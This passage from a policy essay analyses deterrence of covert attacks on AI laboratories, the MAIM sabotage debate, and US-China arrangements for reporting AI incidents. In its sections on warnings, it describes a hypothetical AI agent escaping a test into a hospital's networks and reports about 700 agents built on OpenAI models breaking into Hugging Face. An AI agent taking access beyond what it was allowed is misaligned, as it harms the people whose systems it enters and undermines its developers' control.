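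| 0.5 | 50 | 17 | 8.3 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The formula treats the penalty and the chance of a response as separate, but a government may be less willing to carry out a harsher threat. Suppose that investigators would identify the attacker 60 per cent of the time. The government would impose a penalty of 17 in half of those cases but a more dangerous penalty of 34 in only a fifth of them:

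0.6 × 0.5 × 17 = 5.1

0.6 × 0.2 × 34 = 4.1

The attacker's expected gain is 5, so the smaller threat deters it and the larger one doesn't.

Governments become less willing to retaliate mainly because they fear escalation, which the formula leaves out. The attacker can respond to the penalty with one of its own. If retaliation had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war in which the victim would lose 1,000 units, the expected loss from war would be 20, twice the value of what the attacker took. An attacker that knows this may not believe the threat.

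The formula also assumes that the attacker can avoid the penalty by behaving well. A Chinese laboratory that expects new American sanctions whatever it does loses little by stealing, so a threat must come with a credible promise not to punish a laboratory that doesn't steal. An attacker may also act out of fear as well as greed. A government that believes falling behind in AI would put its survival at risk values success far above the price of a model.

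### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from the fear of falling behind. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, and argue that no great power would let a rival build it alone. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished.

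The three authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked first. They think MAIM is already emerging and that governments should try to make it more stable. MAIM mainly lowers *s* in the formula above, because it makes a rival's bid for superintelligence unlikely to succeed. It is therefore closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that for this reason MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution.

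Several critics doubt that states will be frightened enough to resort to sabotage. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so neither side would gain complete superiority at any single moment. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether one country could get far enough ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Wildeford and his colleague Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

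Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do AI research without human help, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They add that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies' plans will fail. These are good reasons for governments to prepare for such a lead, but they don't show that sabotage would prevent one. MAIM works only if rivals can see each other's progress, disable a dangerous project, agree on what would trigger an attack and keep the attack from growing into a war.

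### Seeing a rival's progress

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, makes the most detailed objection to the first of these premises. Arnold argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are unreliable signs of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as more computing power. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for that reason. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to understand in time, and they would have to watch many laboratories, each perhaps with several sites. Finally, a spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal the methods too, so monitoring would look like theft to the side being watched.

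Arnold distinguishes two errors. A false negative lets a rival reach superintelligence unopposed. With a false positive, a state might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack what it takes for a bid for dominance. False positives could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of making a real bid in a given year, that intelligence agencies would report 80 per cent of real bids, and that they would wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the other years:

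0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095) = about 30 per cent

A government that attacked after every such report would hit a rival that was making no bid about seven times out of ten.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. MIRI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, so it doesn't object to MAIM's aim. But it finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, yet without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

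Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say it does so in any race for superintelligence. They want states to start with the spying they already do and then move to agreed checks, such as confirming where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They are right that spies will misread rivals with or without MAIM, but a mistaken report is much more dangerous if the government receiving it has a policy of sabotaging projects early.

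### Disabling a project

The case for the second premise rests mostly on the physical demands of frontier AI. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Help Net Security reports that the complex Amazon built for Anthropic draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Laboratories also have weak security, and the best chips depend on a fragile supply chain.

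MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy. Their hardware differs from site to site and belongs to different companies, so operators could cut the power before an attack spread to all of it. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also found the threat unconvincing. As Mazarr later summarised it, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

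Whether sabotage stops a project or only slows it depends on how often the attacker can repeat it. Suppose that a project needs six more months of work, and that every three months a new attack costs it one month. It then makes two months of progress in every three:

6 months ÷ (2 ÷ 3) = 9 months

The attacker gains three months. To stop the project altogether, each attack would have to delay it by at least as long as the attacker needs to prepare the next one. That gets harder as the developer fixes the weaknesses that earlier attacks exploited.

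The available wargames fit this pattern. A MIRI essay describes two tabletop exercises, one based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive, in which players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and the essay's author had never seen sabotage halt AI development in a game. These results are suggestive at best, because players know that nobody will really die and the organisers decide how well each attack works. Help Net Security describes a formal model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory that lists the resources rivals could degrade, such as power, water and chips. The model leaves data poisoning and tampering with the chip supply for later work, so it doesn't settle how much covert sabotage could achieve.

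Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money and time on protection, which slows it down, and others could learn about its intentions from its decision to do so. This is plausible, but it weakens the original claim that no state would dare make a bid. The protection also creates a new problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

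### Agreeing on a trigger

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since everyone would know if a missile had destroyed a city. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the trigger for sabotage be an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks has described as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research on AI. An appendix also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks among the capabilities to watch.

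MIRI thinks that a recursion comes too late to be a safe trigger, because by then the rival already has AI that can do research and may be weeks away from something that can't be stopped. Laboratories are also likely to automate their research gradually, so a state could approach the limit in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. An earlier trigger, such as a limit on programming ability, would also restrict commercial models, because better programming helps with AI research but is also what ordinary customers want. The trigger for cyberattacks may already have this problem, since the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its public release, over concerns about its hacking ability.

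Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Early, limited sabotage could show a rival where the limit lies.

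The power-grid example shows that vague threats can work, but a country gives up very little by not attacking a foreign power grid, and an attack would be obvious. If it holds back from automating AI research, it gives up something its companies want every day, and outsiders may not notice if it cheats. MIRI's alternative is to set the limit much earlier, on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which others could see more easily. This would prevent or delay many harmless uses of AI.

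### Limiting escalation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an "escalation ladder" for states that starts with covert sabotage and moves to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. They also recommend putting data centres in remote areas, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and having rivals talk to each other throughout.

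Mazarr quotes Rehman and colleagues, who feared that MAIM would instead produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other obsessively and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. They added that a state could respond to the threat by racing faster, because superintelligence might let it block an attack. Arnold describes a similar spiral, in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to.

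Mazarr's strongest argument is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD by making it policy to strike first. The nuclear balance held because neither side could strike first without being destroyed by the other's surviving weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM differs from MAD, and compare it instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

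They also argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. International law doesn't currently support that. Building a powerful AI model doesn't break any general rule, and many states accept self-defence before an attack only if the attack is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until those norms change, a state that sabotaged a foreign project early would probably be breaking the law.

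Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the whole argument. He takes the case in which the United States leads, and gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America builds superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down:

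0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = about 25 per cent

These are one analyst's guesses, but they also imply a figure he doesn't give. If China acts, the United States has a 40 per cent chance of not backing down:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 = about 17 per cent

By his own estimates, a confrontation in which neither side gives way is about two-thirds as likely as MAIM working. Not every such confrontation would become a war, but a government would need great confidence in the escalation ladder to accept that risk.

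A victim could also blame the wrong attacker. MAIM may not need attribution to work, but a country whose data centre fails will want to know who is responsible, and may guess. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acting as senior American officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government with a standing threat to sabotage its rival's AI would be an obvious suspect after any unexplained failure, even an accidental one.

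Some of the critics would rather make sabotage pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to survive a crisis. Mazarr proposes spreading out, hiding and defending data centres, continuing to invest so that neither side falls far behind, and having both governments promise not to attack each other's AI work. These measures lower *s* for all saboteurs, including those who would never believe a threat. They would not stop a state from building superintelligence recklessly, the danger that led Hendrycks and his colleagues to propose MAIM.

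The two approaches require opposite security policies. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue SL5. But a laboratory can't leave itself open to sabotage by worried governments while keeping out thieves, because both would use the same weaknesses. A government that adopted MAIM in full would have to accept a greater risk that a foreign intelligence service or criminal group would copy the weights of its best models.

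## Talking to rivals about covert threats

A government can talk to a rival without knowing who attacked it, or whether anyone did. Talks can begin before an incident and cost far less than sabotage or sanctions. Their weakness is that the two governments spy on each other and expect to keep doing so.

### What rivals can usefully agree

The easiest aim is to keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American developer's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Washington can tell Beijing that nobody ordered the break-in. Both governments want Beijing to receive that message and believe it.

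Rivals can also put some targets off limits. They might agree not to tamper with the power and cooling controls of each other's data centres, which would still allow ordinary spying. Or they can agree to reciprocal restraint, for example by each removing the code it has hidden in the other's networks. That is harder to arrange, because neither side can show that it has removed everything without revealing how it got in.

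A general promise not to spy would be worth very little. Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting launchers, but to check a ban on AI espionage they would have to see inside the other country's intelligence agencies and laboratories. The temptation to cheat is also strong. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 units a year to each country and a stolen frontier model is worth 10. The victim has a one-in-five chance of discovering the theft, and would then abandon the agreement for five years:

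0.2 × 3 × 5 = 3

Suppose a state that breaks a promise not to steal AI technology gains 10 units and risks an average loss of 3. It does better by keeping the promise only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. These values are invented, but a state that thinks AI will decide its future would value the stolen technology at more than 10.

A ban on sabotage is somewhat easier to keep than a ban on espionage, since damage gives the victim something to investigate. But it would also remove the threat that MAIM depends on, so a government can't sensibly pursue both the ban and MAIM.

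### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to 第一财经's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). It was the first under the trade talks mechanism, but the Biden administration had held official AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the September round.

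President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and each government published its own account of what he and President Trump had agreed to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both accounts.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
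| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. This difference in wording matters little as long as both sides know they mean the same technology, but in an emergency, a Chinese duty officer who received an alert about a "super intelligence incident" might imagine something much worse than a misbehaving software agent.

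A definition of "incident" would have been more useful than a common name. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

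Neither text mentions theft, espionage or sabotage. Washington had wanted to discuss at least part of this. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that protecting intellectual property was set to be near the top of the summit's agenda, and American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could guard together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", but that phrase fits attacks that use AI better than attacks on the people who build it. A sabotaged data centre could count as an "AI incident", though neither government has said it would. The two governments may have discussed spying in private, but there is no public sign that either offered to limit it.

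### From September to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the arrangements in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep them under human control. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents.

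Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the leaders' summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

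Bessent reported the most specific result. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement is therefore weaker than a narrower commitment from November 2024, when the White House recorded in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted people to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent also said that the two leaders did not discuss the spying allegations around Jensen Huang, the most prominent espionage story of the month.

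It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was not a substitute, since it lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

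There is also no public evidence that the channel works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November, ten days before the reported date of the talks, that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments may have settled these points privately. They could show that the channel works, without giving away secrets, by exchanging a test message and announcing that it arrived.

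The AI talks also depend on good relations over trade, because the same officials run both. American limits on renting chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China opposed them. The wider trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What a warning should say

A useful message must quickly give the other government enough information to act on without revealing a new way to attack. The escaped agent in the Chinese hospital's network is one case that might call for such a message.

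| Part of the message | Example | What the sender may want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent left a test at 02:00 GMT and entered hospital networks; nobody ordered it | The method, if others could copy it |
| Which systems | The developer, the type of agent, the network addresses it is using | Details of an unreleased model |
| Whether it continues | The developer has stopped 40 copies and is looking for others | That it has lost control of some |
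| The request | Block these addresses, keep the records and name a technical contact | How much it depends on the other side's help |

The sender should also say what it doesn't know and when it will write again. Otherwise the recipient may mistake an early guess for a firm conclusion and treat a later correction as a lie.

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about when to send such a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites could be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings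 but many more of them, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A sensible compromise would be to report minor break-ins to technical staff within a few days and serious harm to senior officials at once.

A government can warn only about what it knows. Triolo argued that the United States and China first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Even a cooperative company may be slow to understand what has happened. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing could have spent a week investigating an apparent American attack while Washington honestly denied knowing about it.

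American reporting rules have large gaps. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it under that law. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report more serious cyber incidents within hours. The Chinese government may therefore learn of a problem sooner than the American government, though Chinese companies may have reasons to play it down.

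### A training run fails during a crisis

Suppose China has begun a large military exercise around Taiwan when a cluster of 100,000 chips in Texas stops during a training run. The cooling system has shut off, and engineers find a change in its control software that none of them remembers making. American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that China is responsible.

They could ask Beijing directly, but a denial would tell them almost nothing, because a guilty government would deny it too. If a guilty government denies responsibility 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one 99 per cent of the time, the chance of Chinese responsibility after a denial is:

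(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.99) = about 19 per cent

A fact that the Americans can check is worth much more. Perhaps Chinese data centres use the same cooling controllers, and some of them failed the same way after the manufacturer's last update. Suppose that an innocent China could supply such a record 30 per cent of the time, and a guilty one could find or forge a convincing record 3 per cent of the time. If Beijing sends one, the chance that it is responsible falls to:

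(0.20 × 0.03) ÷ (0.20 × 0.03 + 0.80 × 0.30) = about 2 per cent

Washington should therefore ask whether China has seen similar faults. It should also ask Beijing to end any activity that might be affecting the site, and word the request so that China can comply without admitting anything. This gives Beijing a way to stop if it has gone further than it intended.

The Americans have to reveal when the failure happened and the make of the controller to get a useful answer. They should add that they have not blamed anyone. They can leave out which model was in training, how far the run had got and how they found the altered software. Concealing the failure would achieve little, since such a large, sudden drop in electricity demand would show up on the power grid and probably in the press.

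The officials in Beijing who receive the message may not know the answer. They have to ask the Ministry of State Security and the military, which may have to ask contractors. An immediate denial could be wrong, so they would do better to reply that they are checking and will answer by a stated time. They might discover that Chinese spies had entered the controller only to watch the site and had shut it down by mistake. Confessing would expose the operation, but a false denial could be disastrous if the Americans already had proof. China could instead remove its code, then truthfully tell Washington that no Chinese operation is affecting the site now.

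If the failed cluster were in Shanghai, China would face the same choice about what to reveal. It would also have more reason for suspicion, because American analysts have publicly argued for sabotaging Chinese AI projects.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

Press reports have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The real hotline, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963, was a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters had taken about half a day to reach President Kennedy. Text gave each side time to translate and think, and operators tested the line every hour.

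The hotline's best use was much like an incident message. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American ship gathering intelligence off Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, and asked him to inform the relevant parties. The message covered what had happened, the movement that Moscow might misread, the reason for it and what Johnson wanted Kosygin to do.

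The Soviet navy could watch where those aircraft went, whereas China can't easily check an American statement about a runaway agent. A hotline also requires somebody to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline for AI could easily keep the hourly tests, written messages and permanent staff, but the governments would have to add engineers who can understand a technical warning.

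The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in May 1972, dealt with spying more directly. Their ships had been following each other closely, and some had collided. The agreement required ships on surveillance to keep far enough away to avoid a collision and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's vessels, but it left both navies free to keep watching each other. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. American officials credited the agreement with a clear fall in dangerous encounters, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

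A similar rule for AI might accept that intelligence services will try to copy models, but forbid them to change or disable anything. Violations would be harder to recognize than at sea, where a captain can see how close another ship is, because hidden code that lets a spy read files can often delete them too. A victim who finds the code can't tell which the intruder intended. The rule would work best for systems that hold few secrets, such as cooling controls, where a foreign service has little reason to be present other than sabotage.

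China and the United States have held talks on maritime safety since 1998. China suspended them in August 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI channel suspended in the same way would be unavailable when the two sides most needed it.

Military contacts were going better in late 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The AI channel's designers could borrow from both. But even in this familiar field, disagreements among American officials were slowing work on a new memorandum about preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation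 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### The UN's rules for cyberspace

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should protect the integrity of supply chains and respond to appropriate requests for help. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms.

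That December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had helped write a rule against this kind of attack a few months earlier. The norms gave other governments agreed language for a complaint, but they included no inspections or penalties.

The UN's 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace would give AI developers uneven protection. Sabotaging a data centre would break the norm against damaging critical infrastructure if the centre counts as critical, which each state decides for itself. Copying a model's weights would probably break none of the norms, since they don't ban espionage. A government that wants to rely on the norms should announce beforehand which AI facilities it considers critical, although the list would also help an attacker choose targets.

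Private talks sometimes achieve more than public rules. American officials accuse a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon of hiding in the networks of American ports, water systems and other utilities. China publicly denies this. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a closed meeting in Geneva had made indirect remarks that the Americans understood as an admission and as a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, Washington learned something about China's purpose from the meeting, but it got no promise to stop.

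### The Obama–Xi understanding of 2015

The closest precedent for a deal on the theft of AI secrets is the understanding that Presidents Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised timely answers to requests for help with cybercrime investigations, ministerial meetings twice a year and a hotline for disputes about those requests.

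The promise still allowed each country to spy for national security. It covered only theft by computer, so it did not cover sabotage or recruiting an employee who memorizes a method.

China agreed under pressure. In April 2015 Obama had authorized sanctions over cyberattacks, including thefts of trade secrets. At the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi's visit, The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to impose them on Chinese companies. In September Xi sent his domestic security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of urgent talks. Sanctions announced just before a state visit would have embarrassed Xi, and after he made the promise, the administration did not impose them.

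The security company FireEye counted about 60 active break-ins by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, soon after the United States indicted the five Chinese officers, so Xi's promise in September 2015 can't explain all of it. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped soldiers from hacking for private clients. He may also have wanted to take control of operations that caused diplomatic trouble for little gain.

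The hackers may simply have become harder to detect. If they carried out 100 intrusions a month throughout, and the share FireEye could detect fell from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, its count would have dropped from 60 to 10 without any restraint. FireEye itself thought China had moved towards fewer, more focused operations. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers connected to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the announcement, starting the next day. CrowdStrike said it had blocked them, so it could not show what they would have taken.

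In March 2018 the US Trade Representative's investigation of Chinese trade practices found that China still used hacking to get confidential business information. An update in November said that the thefts appeared to be growing more frequent and sophisticated. When prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers in December, the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said that China had broken its commitment. China denied the accusations. The Trade Representative was building a case for tariffs and had reason to stress the worst evidence. The Director of National Intelligence, who had less of a stake in the tariffs, had told Congress in February that Chinese hacking continued, but at significantly lower volumes than before the understanding.

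The promise and the threat behind it probably reduced theft for a year or two. Two years is a long time in AI, so a similar reduction would be valuable even if nobody expected it to last. To get one, the United States would need to make a specific threat that it was willing both to carry out and to drop. That is harder now that Chinese companies expect new restrictions whatever they do.

The old wording would not work well for frontier AI, since China could steal a model for its military and later let a company use it. The two governments would also disagree about distillation, because China doesn't accept that collecting a model's answers is theft. A new text would have to name the acts it covers, such as breaking into a developer's network to copy unreleased weights or using false accounts to extract hidden reasoning. Each government would then have to decide whether to give up the same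 acts against the other's laboratories, and the United States has never promised not to spy on China's most advanced technology.
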